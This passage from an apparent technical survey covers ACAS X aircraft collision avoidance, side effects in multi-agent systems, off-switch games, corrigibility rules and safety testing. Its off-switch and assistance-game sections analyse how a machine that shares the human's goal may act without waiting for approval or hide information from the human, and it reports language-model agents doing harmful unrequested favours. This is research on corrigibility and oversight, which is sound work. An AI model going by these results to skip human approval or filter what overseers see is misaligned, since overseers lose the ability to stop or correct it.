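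TCAS follows rules that experts wrote by hand. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines, and if the paths come too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilots respond after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest instruction that gives enough. Many other rules cover exceptions, and changing one can affect safety and alert rates in ways that are hard to foresee. This became a problem as traffic grew and TCAS produced more unnecessary alerts.

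ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table of costs that engineers compute in advance. Each situation in the table is a combination of the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the current instruction to the pilots, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The version that Asmar and Kochenderfer tested had about 15 million situations. A program works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates the expected cost of each instruction in each situation. The calculation treats the other aircraft's acceleration and the pilots' response delay as random.

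A near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The 2013 version gave a near-collision a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.0025. Ignoring other penalties, an alert was therefore worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. Reversing an instruction had a penalty of 0.008, more than three times that of an alert, because pilots lose trust in a system that keeps changing its instructions.

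The table sometimes recommends doing nothing in situations that look urgent. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, two aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude. The best policy gives no instruction at first, because it isn't yet clear whether the other aircraft will end up above or below. It also gives none just before a collision, when it is too late for a climb or descent to help.

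### Averaging over where the other aircraft may be

TCAS acts on a single estimate of the other aircraft's position. ACAS X uses a belief, stored as a set of possible situations sᵢ with weights wᵢ. It looks up the cost J of each instruction a in every one of them, interpolating between table entries, and chooses the instruction with the lowest average:

$$\text{cost}(a) = \sum_i w_i\, J(s_i, a).$$

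Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft will pass above and a 30% chance that it will pass below. If the penalty is 0.4 for moving towards it and 0.01 for moving away, the average penalty is 0.283 for a climb and 0.127 for a descent, so ACAS X recommends a descent. This takes very little computing because the planning was done in advance and its results are stored in the table.

The method, known as QMDP, assigns no value to gathering information because it computes each entry in the table as if the agent will know the exact state from the next step on. This can lead the rover to make a poor choice. Suppose tunnel A is worth 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is rocky, and tunnel B is worth 6. Waiting for a moment reduces the reward by 0.1, and taking a reading reduces it by 0.15.

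| Action | Value in the table: clear / rocky | Average at 50% | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A | 10 / 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Enter B | 6 / 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then choose | 9.9 / 5.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Take one reading, then choose | 9.85 / 5.85 | 7.85 | 6.85 |

Taking a reading is the best of these options, but a rover using QMDP would wait instead, because QMDP assumes the rover will know the terrain a moment later. Waiting gives the rover no new information, so it would keep waiting and never enter either tunnel.

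This weakness matters much less for aircraft. ACAS X receives a threatening aircraft's position about once per second whether the pilots it advises climb, descend or do neither, so it rarely has to give up anything to learn more.

### Keeping two aircraft from both climbing

If both aircraft have a collision-avoidance system, the systems must choose opposite vertical directions. When one system selects a climb, it sends the other a message that forbids climbing. Usually the first to choose keeps its choice. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other must reverse. ACAS X complies with such a message by giving the forbidden direction a penalty large enough to rule it out. The messages work like the promises that Brorholt and colleagues arrange in a fixed order, but the aircraft make them during flight. Asmar and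 Kochenderfer knew of no failure of this coordination in TCAS operations up to 2013.

They tested several versions of the coordination rules on 500,000 simulated encounters, running each encounter twice so that each aircraft had priority once. The risk figures give the probability of a near-collision as a percentage of its probability without any system. The last column gives the share of encounters in which at least one aircraft received an alert.

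| Equipment and coordination | Near-collision risk | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Both ACAS X, no coordination | 4.92% | 28.4% |
| Both ACAS X, opposite directions required | 1.07% | 28.4% |
| Also, the aircraft with priority respects an earlier choice | 0.59% | 28.4% |
| Also, no quick reversals at close range | 0.33% | 28.4% |
| Both TCAS | 0.88% | 53.2% |
| One ACAS X, one TCAS | 0.29% or 0.37% | 53.4% |

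With the full set of rules, ACAS X had 63% less near-collision risk than TCAS and alerted in 47% fewer encounters. These figures are for a 2013 development version, and the alert rates are shares of close encounters, not of flights. When one aircraft used ACAS X and the other used TCAS, the TCAS aircraft still alerted as usual, so the overall alert rate stayed high.

The ban on quick reversals compensates for a flaw in the table, which was computed as if the other aircraft had no collision-avoidance system and moved at random. The table therefore doesn't account for a coordinated response. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft with priority did not detect in time that the other was already moving out of its way. It reversed twice, and the two passed with 35 feet of vertical separation. When ACAS X had to keep its direction for ten seconds after receiving a conflicting message at close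 range, the separation was 385 feet.

An earlier attempt to plan for both aircraft in one model had brought little benefit, and simpler coordination rules had outperformed it. The designers could therefore keep a table for one aircraft and add a few coordination rules.

### Several aircraft at once

Adding a third aircraft to the table would require at least three more variables, which would make the table far too large. ACAS X instead looks up the cost of each instruction separately for each nearby aircraft. It then finds each instruction's highest cost across those aircraft and chooses the instruction for which that cost is lowest.

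Suppose a planner gives a climb a penalty of 11 for one aircraft and 0 for another, and gives a descent penalties of 7 and 8. If it adds the penalties, it will choose the climb, with a total of 11 against 15, even though the climb brings a high risk from the first aircraft. If it compares the larger penalty for each manoeuvre, it will choose the descent, with 8 against 11. Adding also counts the penalty for an alert once per aircraft, although the pilots receive only one alert, and this can delay the alert.

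If one aircraft is above the pilots' own and another is below, ACAS X may tell the pilots to level off and pass between them. This works well if the other two also move away, but they may not have a system that tells them to. The table shows near-collision risk in simulated encounters between three aircraft, again as a percentage of the risk without any system.

| Aircraft with a system | TCAS | ACAS X |
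|---|---|---|
| One | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Two | 11.7% | 10.6% |
| All three | 8.4% | 7.2% |

Both systems were much less effective in encounters among several aircraft than in those between two. When two of the aircraft were equipped, ACAS X also caused 43% more near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened, often because avoiding one aircraft sent the pilots towards the unequipped one. ACAS X can't alert earlier for several aircraft than for one, even though passing above or below all of them may take longer.

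### Pilots who respond late or not at all

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Under current procedures, pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system over the controller, but the system still has to allow for pilots who don't comply. Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated late and unresponsive pilots in encounters between two aircraft with the same system, and the results depended on whether the late or unresponsive pilot was in the aircraft with priority.

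| Pilot response | TCAS: near-collision risk | ACAS X: near-collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond normally | 0.88% | 0.33% |
| One responds two seconds late | 1.15% to 1.25% | 0.74% to 0.80% |
| One doesn't respond | 5.1% to 7.4% | 2.9% to 3.8% |

ACAS X was safer than TCAS in every case, but a two-second delay more than doubled the risk with ACAS X, while the risk with TCAS rose by about a third. The ban on quick reversals assumes some cooperation. If the pilot without priority ignores the instruction, the ban raises the risk from 2.5% to 2.9%.

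In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve found that pilots' behaviour usually affected the risk far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. A slow response can even be worse than none. In one simulated encounter, a pilot who never responded passed the other aircraft with 450 feet of vertical separation. When the same pilot responded slowly, both aircraft changed direction and nearly collided.

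### Drones that never get past each other

ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, also advises remote pilots how to keep a comfortable distance long before a collision is close. In Stroeve's simulations, two drones on converging courses could repeatedly turn away from each other, steer back towards their destinations and meet again. Like the freezing robot, they stayed safe but never reached their destinations. This could happen even if only one drone manoeuvred, depending on details such as their speeds. The simulated remote pilot contributed by always turning back towards the planned route as soon as the guidance allowed.

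The guidance uses the other drone's position and motion, but not where either drone is meant to go. Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, let the drones share their planned routes once they detect a conflict. A central planner then adjusts one route at a time until the changes become small. None of the simulated drones got stuck, and they all kept the required distance. But the method works only if all the drones, which would otherwise act independently, share their plans and accept the new routes.

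### Simulation, flight tests and approval

Developers tested ACAS X mainly in simulated encounters. They used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other, including how speed, altitude and other quantities are related. They ran ACAS X on new encounters drawn from this model, and spent 15 months adjusting its penalties and repeating the tests.

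A common shortcut in tests of aircraft collision avoidance systems is to simulate each encounter once without sensor errors, then add a random altitude error to the final distance between the aircraft. This leaves out the effect of altitude errors during the encounter, which can change the instruction that the pilots receive and therefore the outcome. When Stroeve included the errors from the start, the estimated near-collision risk for ACAS Xa was 63% higher in encounters with horizontal turns, 20% higher in those with changes in vertical speed, and 10% higher in those with both. For TCAS, the increases were only 6% to 8%. ACAS Xa may have been affected more because its developers tuned it in tests that used the shortcut, which made it less robust to the errors those tests left out. An independent test should therefore use different assumptions from those that guided the design.

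Developers used flight tests to check whether the simulations were realistic. They flew 279 scripted encounters, found performance problems, and used the results to correct the simulation tools. Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic warnings and tracking. These tests were too small to directly measure the risk of something as rare as a collision, but they showed how pilots reacted to the alerts.

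Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers then agreed on a common standard, which includes the program code for ACAS Xa. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued instructions for manufacturers that want to build it. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, international standards now allow ACAS X as an alternative to the current TCAS version, 7.1. However, only ACAS Xa has been shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace.

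FlightGlobal reports that a European rule in effect since 10 March 2025 requires either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1 on aircraft that may carry more than 19 passengers or weigh over 5.7 tonnes at take-off. The European Union (2025) gives operators of smaller aircraft the same choice if they install such a system voluntarily, and exempts drones from the requirement. ACAS Xa is therefore an approved but optional replacement for TCAS in 2026.

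ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is meant to extend this protection. Katz and colleagues see the need for it in the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington, which TCAS did not prevent even though it worked as intended.

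## Side effects and human oversight when information is divided

Designers of a collision-avoidance system know which harm they want to prevent, but a system can also cause harm that nobody included in its objective. A self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys every traffic rule may still soak them by driving through a puddle. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, call such harms *negative side effects*, meaning undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones.

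An agent can learn about side effects from feedback, or it can leave risky decisions to a human. Both are harder when information is divided, because feedback is easiest to use when a single agent sees the full state, and leaving a decision to a human works best when the human knows everything the agent knows.

### Feedback that doesn't identify the state

An agent that sees the state can learn a penalty for each state in which people complain and plan to avoid those states. If the state is hidden, the agent can link a complaint only to its belief about the state at that time. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent can then receive conflicting feedback for the same belief, and that its caution depends on how it combines this feedback.

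Suppose the rover crosses patches of cave floor that may be covered in rare lichen, which its sensor can barely distinguish from bare rock. It has crossed ten patches, each time with a 20% belief that lichen was present. An operator inspected the tracks afterwards and reported damage on two patches, with a penalty of 10 for each, and none on the other eight. Going around a patch reduces the rover's reward by 3.

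| How the rover uses the reports | Estimated penalty | Decision | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the average | 2 | Cross | 2 |
| Assumes the worst | 10 | Go around | 3 |
| Follows the majority | 0 | Cross | 2 |
| Sees the lichen and knows it matters | 10 or 0 | Go around lichen only | 0.6 |

The rover has to work out from damage reports both whether a patch contained lichen and whether lichen matters. It could infer either one from a report if it already knew the other. Reports from patches with different estimated chances of lichen can help separate the two. For example, an average penalty of 2 where the rover thought lichen was 20% likely and 8 where it thought lichen was 80% likely would fit a penalty of 10 for lichen and none for rock. But this requires many reports and accurate beliefs, and feedback is often scarce, biased or late.

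### Dividing the blame for a joint harm

In a team, the agents may also not know which of them caused the harm. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may bother nobody, but three at once block the way for human workers. Each robot's plan is harmless by itself, so testing the robots separately would not reveal the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that most work on AI safety still focuses on a single system.

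*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method called RECON. Each robot first plans its own task as if it were alone. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty for the combined plans and divides it among the robots. Each robot then plans again with its share as a second objective.

To divide the penalty, RECON asks how much lower it would have been if one robot had done something different, such as carrying a smaller shelf, while everything else stayed the same. It changes only features that matter for the side effect and that the robot controls. Let R(s) be the joint penalty in state s, R_max the largest possible penalty, and mᵢ the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by itself. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i's share Bᵢ is

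$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\max} + R(s) - m_i\big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R(s).$$

Suppose the joint penalty is 10, which is also the maximum:

| Robot | Lowest penalty it could have achieved | b | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Robot 1 could have prevented most of the harm and gets the largest share of the blame. The formula accounts for the direction of a robot's influence, which the split cost of Zheng and colleagues ignores. But because R_max enters every robot's score, robot 3 gets a quarter of the blame even though it could not have reduced the penalty.

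The shares cover only situations that arise under the original plans, and new plans may lead to other situations. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also tested versions that use supervised learning to predict penalties in unseen situations. One of these versions also learned from the hypothetical alternatives that RECON had used.

The simulations covered three domains, with five layouts of each and up to 100 robots. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots had to keep food away from garbage bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves through corridors. With half of the robots replanning, all versions of RECON reduced side effects more than two alternatives did. One alternative, "difference reward", compares the actual penalty with what it would have been if one robot had behaved differently. The other, "considerate reward", has each robot weigh its own reward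 against its effects on others. The table shows the running time in minutes for 100 robots.

| Domain | Considerate reward | Difference reward | RECON | RECON with learned penalties and alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Kitchen | 121.3 | 174.4 | 205.1 | 288.0 |
| Warehouse | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 19.0 |

The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, whereas for many team planners it grows exponentially. In a test with two real wheeled robots, the share of side-effect states fell from 40.33% with the original plans to 10.33% with the last version in the table. It was 38.86% with difference reward and 46.83% with considerate reward. The layout of the test area made some side effects unavoidable.

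This efficiency depends on the strong assumptions that each robot's movements and task reward are independent of the other robots' and that the monitor already has the penalty for every joint state. RECON therefore helps identify which robots contributed to a harm, but not which hidden state the team was in. It also puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects, which Saisubramanian and colleagues consider unsuitable for safety-critical harms. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) covers the more general problem of assigning blame for any shortfall from the best joint performance, including when the agents' policies are uncertain.

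Rules against harm can also block useful cooperation. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied language-model agents that made changes for one another when the usual reviewer was unavailable. On tasks where such a favour could do damage, 43.7% of completed favours harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. A rule that lets each agent change only what its own task requires would prevent the harmful favours, but also the harmless ones.

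### The off-switch game with private information

Leaving the decision to a human could prevent a harm, if the machine has a reason to wait for the human's answer. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied this in the *off-switch game*, where a machine's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting immediately is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2 on average, because the human will allow the action only when it is worth 4.

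That result assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. Their game has two players, a human and a machine, and one round:

1. Chance selects a state, and each player receives a private observation that may depend on it.
2. The machine acts immediately, switches itself off, or waits for the human.
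3. If the machine waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off.
4. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

In their simplest example, the human wants to delete some files, and the machine has code that might do it. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The machine knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The payoffs for running it are:

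| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the code type. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human switches the machine off. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human allows it. The average payoff over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

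The players do better if the machine runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and allows the code on version 2.0, but each refusal now stops modern code that would have crashed the computer. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible without messages. The human never gets a chance to use the off switch on legacy code, even though the human is rational and both players have the same goal.

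Waiting can signal information here, just as backing up could signal "rocky" to the rover's teammate. If the machine waits only with modern code, the human can infer the code type from the wait. It would be better still if the machine could report the code type directly and then wait, because the human would then allow only the two combinations that work, for an average payoff of 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that it is optimal for the machine to always wait if it has no relevant information that the human lacks, and to never wait if the human has no relevant information that the machine lacks. These results hold even if neither player knows the full state. Finding the best pair of policies for this one-round game is NP-complete, which is easier than the general team problem but still hard.

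### How more information can lead to less waiting

Between these two extremes, telling the human more can make the machine wait less. In another version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely. Running A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three systems respectively, and running B is worth −5, 3 and 3.

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the machine always to wait and for the human to allow the code only on 2.0. This earns 1 on average. If the human sees the full version number, always waiting earns 1.17. But the players earn 1.33 if the machine runs A immediately and waits only with B, because the human then knows the code is B and can correctly refuse it on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. The extra detail makes knowing the code type more valuable to the human, and the machine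 can convey the type only by waiting selectively. Garber and colleagues show that giving the machine less information can also make it wait less.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Their example has a tie when the machine has two messages, so the version below raises one payoff slightly to break it. The machine sees case X, Y or Z, and the human sees one of four equally likely signals. The table shows the payoff if the action goes ahead; otherwise the payoff is 0.

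| Human's signal | X (25%) | Y (25%) | Z (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| 2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| 4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

The best plan depends on how many different messages the machine can send before the players act:

| Messages available | Machine's best plan | How often it waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, which conveys nothing | Always wait | 100% | 7.5 |
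| Two | Report X or Y and wait, but act immediately in Z | 50% | 9.875 |
| Three | Report the case and always wait | 100% | 10.375 |

The machine has only two messages for three cases. If it waited in all three, Z would have to share a message with X or Y, and the human could no longer respond correctly to both. Acting immediately in Z avoids this, and a mistake there lowers the payoff by only 2. The gain is small, because the best plan that always waits earns 9.75. If X and Y are rarer and their payoffs proportionally larger, the machine may wait arbitrarily rarely.

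More information and more messages never lower the average payoff when both players play optimally. This isn't true when the human draws no conclusions from the machine's decision to wait. In one example by Garber and colleagues, giving such a human more detail lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3.

### When a machine has reason to hide information

The off-switch game is a special case of an *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether a machine that fully shares the human's goal would ever make the human's observations less informative. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given the human a more informative signal.

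In the main example, the human asks for a list of software versions and installs one of them. Only the machine knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and it cannot send a message. Its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If one of four versions is compatible and the human chooses at random, shortening the list raises the chance of success from 25% to 100%.

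Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of policies requires interference of this kind. The need disappears if the machine has no private information or can send unlimited messages that the human understands. It also disappears if interference is judged over the machine's whole policy rather than action by action. A human who knows that the machine removes incompatible versions learns something from the short list that the full list would not show.

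A different reason arises if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which option is better, so its expected value is 4. In a standard model of human error, the probability of choosing the better option is

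$$\frac{e^{v}}{e^{v}+1},$$

where v is the difference in value that the human perceives. With the summary, the human chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the full page, the human is right 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73.1% of the time when it is 1, and earns 3.86. The model assumes that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on people.

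Interference can also help a machine learn the human's preferences from their choices, though this is unnecessary if the two can communicate freely with each other. In a simulated game with five products, when the machine had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more private information the machine had, the more products were worth hiding, but only up to a point, because each hidden product also deprived the human of useful information.

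### What these theorems assume

The theorems about the off-switch game assume that both players have the same payoff, understand the game and play optimally. They also assume that asking the human carries no penalty and that there is only one round. The examples prove that a shared goal doesn't guarantee deference, but they don't show how often real systems would act without waiting. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such situations are common.

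Garber and colleagues argue that a machine acting without permission is a concern even if it does so only when this raises the human's expected payoff. The payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, so an optimal plan could be undesirable, and the human would have lost the chance to stop it.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the original off-switch result holds only if the machine is properly uncertain about its objective and treats the human's decisions as reasonably rational evidence about that objective. The machine has less reason to wait for the human's decision if it is overconfident or the human is irrational.

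### Better-informed humans and fixed rules

One remedy is to give the human all of the machine's relevant information. Always waiting is then optimal, but giving the human only some of that information can backfire, as the version-number example shows. People also have limited time to read what a machine reports. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore studies when to use limited human oversight, instead of assuming that the human can review every action.

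Another option is to make waiting a fixed rule, so that it doesn't depend on the machine calculating that waiting pays. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the machine five separate objectives. In order of priority, they are to wait for the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes, and do the task. The machine maximises

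$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0,$$

where U₁ is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. The weights must be far enough apart that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one. In the file example, task payoffs range from −5 to +5, so acting without permission can improve the task payoff by at most 10. If the task has a weight of 1, and leaving aside the three objectives in between, any α₁ above 5 makes breaking the rule cost more than that. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights the machine always waits in the one-round game, however the information is divided and even if the human makes mistakes.

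Without messages, the rule lowers the average payoff in the file example from 1.75 to 1. With messages, the rule need not lower the payoff, because a machine that has to wait still gains by truthfully reporting the code type, which raises the payoff to 2.

Deference also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. On version 1.0, a human who approved every request would lose 1 on average, even if the machine always waited for an answer. To guarantee that the human benefits, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the machine off whenever the action looks worse than stopping, and that stopping isn't harmful on average.

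A real machine would have to learn these objectives from data and would make errors. In the one-round game, Nayebi's bound on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to those errors. Over several rounds, the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, this growth factor is 1 for a single round and about 340,000 for 100 rounds, so the learned objectives would have to be almost perfect for the bound to be useful over that many rounds.

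*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a given goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts shutdown. The method works for any goal, so it doesn't require a machine that already pursues the human's interests, as the off-switch game does.

A fixed rule must also specify when it applies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on them. For example, a delivery drone can safely cut its motors on the ground, but over a crowd it should land first.

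## Testing whether the finished system is safe

A delivery drone may cut its motors over a crowd even if its designers wrote the right rule. A designer therefore has to check three things about a finished system: whether the policy meets the safety requirement in the model, whether the model matches the world, and whether the running program follows the policy that the designer analysed. The rover could hit rocks even if its policy is provably safe for a sensor that is right 80% of the time, because dust on the lens could make the sensor less accurate or the program could contain an error.

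### Checking the policy against the model

A *model checker* is a program that calculates the probability of failure directly from the model, without simulating individual runs. It can do this for one fixed policy or leave the agents' choices open. If the choices are open, it finds the highest possible failure probability by assuming the worst allowed action at every step:

$$p_{\max}(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,p_{\max}(s').$$

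A(s) is the set of joint actions that the shield allows in state s. The checker sets p_max to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the formula repeatedly until the values converge. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives the lowest possible failure probability. Every policy's failure probability lies between these bounds, so if the upper bound is acceptable, the designer can retrain the agents without repeating the check. Yang and Yoshida used the model checker PRISM in this way for their blind agents.

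Suppose the rover takes one reading, and a shield lets it enter tunnel A only after "clear". The lower bound is 0%, because the rover can always choose B. The upper bound is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, the probability that the tunnel is rocky and the sensor misses the rocks.

The bounds can also be too wide to be useful, because the standard calculation allows choices to depend on the hidden state. If exactly one tunnel is rocky and the rover takes no reading, every real policy hits rocks half the time. But the checker gives bounds of 0% and 100%, because it also includes policies that choose a tunnel based on where the rocks are. Limiting the check to policies that use only observations would fix this, but it would bring back the difficulty of solving a POMDP.

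Extra agents quickly make the calculation infeasible. The 4 × 4 grids that Yang and Yoshida tested have seven free cells, and each agent has five actions:

| Agents | Arrangements | Joint actions | Combinations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 25 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 343 | 125 | 42,875 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 3,125 | 53 million |
| 10 | 282 million | 9.8 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The checker must also track the memory state of each agent's shield. If each shield had ten memory states, the number of arrangements for ten agents would be multiplied by another ten billion. Model checkers can store similar states together, which often helps, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

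### How many runs without a failure are enough

For larger systems, designers usually run the finished program many times in a simulator. This also tests the program's code, because a coding error that the mathematical analysis left out can still cause a crash in simulation.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, this probability must be at most 5% for p = 0.001:

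$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 2{,}995.$$

As a rule of thumb, to show that a system's failure rate is below some limit, the designer needs about three divided by that limit in runs without a failure. A limit of one in a million takes about three million runs. For a limit of one in a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000 runs if none fail, about 4,700 if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail.

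The designer has to choose the number of runs in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a lucky streak. If the designer changes the policy after a failure, the count starts again. The runs must also represent the conditions the system will meet, since three thousand runs in the same ten caves provide little evidence about an eleventh.

### Searching for rare failures

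In ordinary simulation, nothing goes wrong in most runs. Suppose the rover takes four readings and enters tunnel A only if all four are "clear". It hits rocks if the tunnel is rocky and the sensor is wrong all four times, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.08%. A tester would see one failure in 1,250 runs on average.

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. The tester could simulate only rocky tunnels and raise the sensor's error rate from 20% to 80%, so that 0.8⁴ = 41% of runs fail. Each failure then counts for only

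$$\frac{0.5}{1} \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^4 = 0.00195$$

of a failure, because that is how much less likely the same run is in reality. The average is again 0.41 × 0.00195 = 0.08%. With 1,000 of these runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 4% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about 870,000 runs for the same precision.

Another method, called splitting, saves runs that have come close to failure and continues each one many times with different random events. A tester can also use an optimiser to look for the most harmful disturbances that are still plausible. This search is good for finding faults, but it doesn't by itself show how often they occur.

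All of these methods depend on the simulator's assumptions. If dust makes every reading repeat the first, the rover's risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, or 125 times the estimate. No amount of sampling would reveal this unless the tester had included the dust in the simulator.

### Whether the model is right

A designer can test the model by comparing its predictions with recordings that were not used to build it. For example, if the rover estimated a 5.9% probability of rocks in each of 1,000 tunnels, about 59 of those tunnels should have been rocky.

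Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that a learned model needs more than good average accuracy. A planner looks for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to pick those whose outcomes the model overestimates. If a model is right about 99 of 100 routes but shows a shortcut through a wall on the last one, the planner may choose that route every time. Tests of the model's accuracy should therefore include the situations the planner steers towards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also note that a model may keep everything it needs to predict reward and still drop a detail that matters for safety, such as an obstacle that has gone out of view.

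### Whether the program does what the designer analysed

An online planner such as POMCP never writes out its whole policy, so a designer can inspect only the decisions it has made. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) checks these decisions against an expert's expectations. The expert writes a rule with unknown thresholds, such as "open a door only if the probability that it is safe is at least x". A solver finds the thresholds that fit as many recorded decisions as possible, and the method flags decisions that are far from the resulting rule.

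To test this, they planted faults in POMCP. In the Tiger problem, they set the exploration constant too low, which made 24% of decisions wrong in the worst setting. In one recording from that setting, the fitted rule was to open a door only when at least 96.6% confident. The method flagged 637 of 2,659 decisions, the same ones that were wrong according to an exact solution.

One test, on a RockSample problem with 11 rocks, reduced the number of particles, which also reduced the number of simulations per decision. A rule required the rover to be at least 80% confident that a rock was valuable before sampling it.

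| Particles | Samples taken with too little confidence |
|---|---|
| 32,768 or more | 0 |
| 16,384 | 15 |
| 8,192 | 35 |
| 4,096 | 135 |
| 2,048 | 237 |

Running the planner with fewer particles to save time can make it less safe without causing an error message. The method also does not check whether the recorded beliefs are accurate. If a faulty particle filter assigns a 99% probability that a dangerous door is safe, opening the door satisfies the rule, so the designer has to test the filter separately.

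### Changing the sensors, delays and teammates

A designer can also change one condition at a time to find out how far the system can depart from its model before it fails. Sensor tests should include errors that persist or affect several agents at once, as well as independent noise.

Delays need a separate test because they can make a correct safety rule fail. In the barrier example, the rule lets the rover drive at two metres per second when it is two metres from a wall. If its distance readings arrive one second late, it keeps driving at that speed for the first second and hits the wall without slowing down. Under this rule, a rover that always drives at the speed limit will eventually hit the wall if the delay is longer than about 0.37 seconds.

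Teams of agents also need tests with unfamiliar teammates and with different numbers of agents. Two robots that always keep left can pass each other in a corridor, and so can two that always keep right, but a robot that keeps left will collide with one that keeps right. Testing each robot only with its usual partner would miss this. In Yang and Yoshida's grids, adding a third agent caused no collisions but could leave the permissive shield without a safe action.

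### Small disturbances that defeat a safe team

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well teams of trained agents keep to their safety limits when someone slightly alters some agents' observations. Their method chooses alterations that raise the safety cost even if the other agents try to compensate. The table shows the average cost per run in a simulated manipulation task with six agents, three of which received altered observations. The last column gives results for the stronger of the method's two versions.

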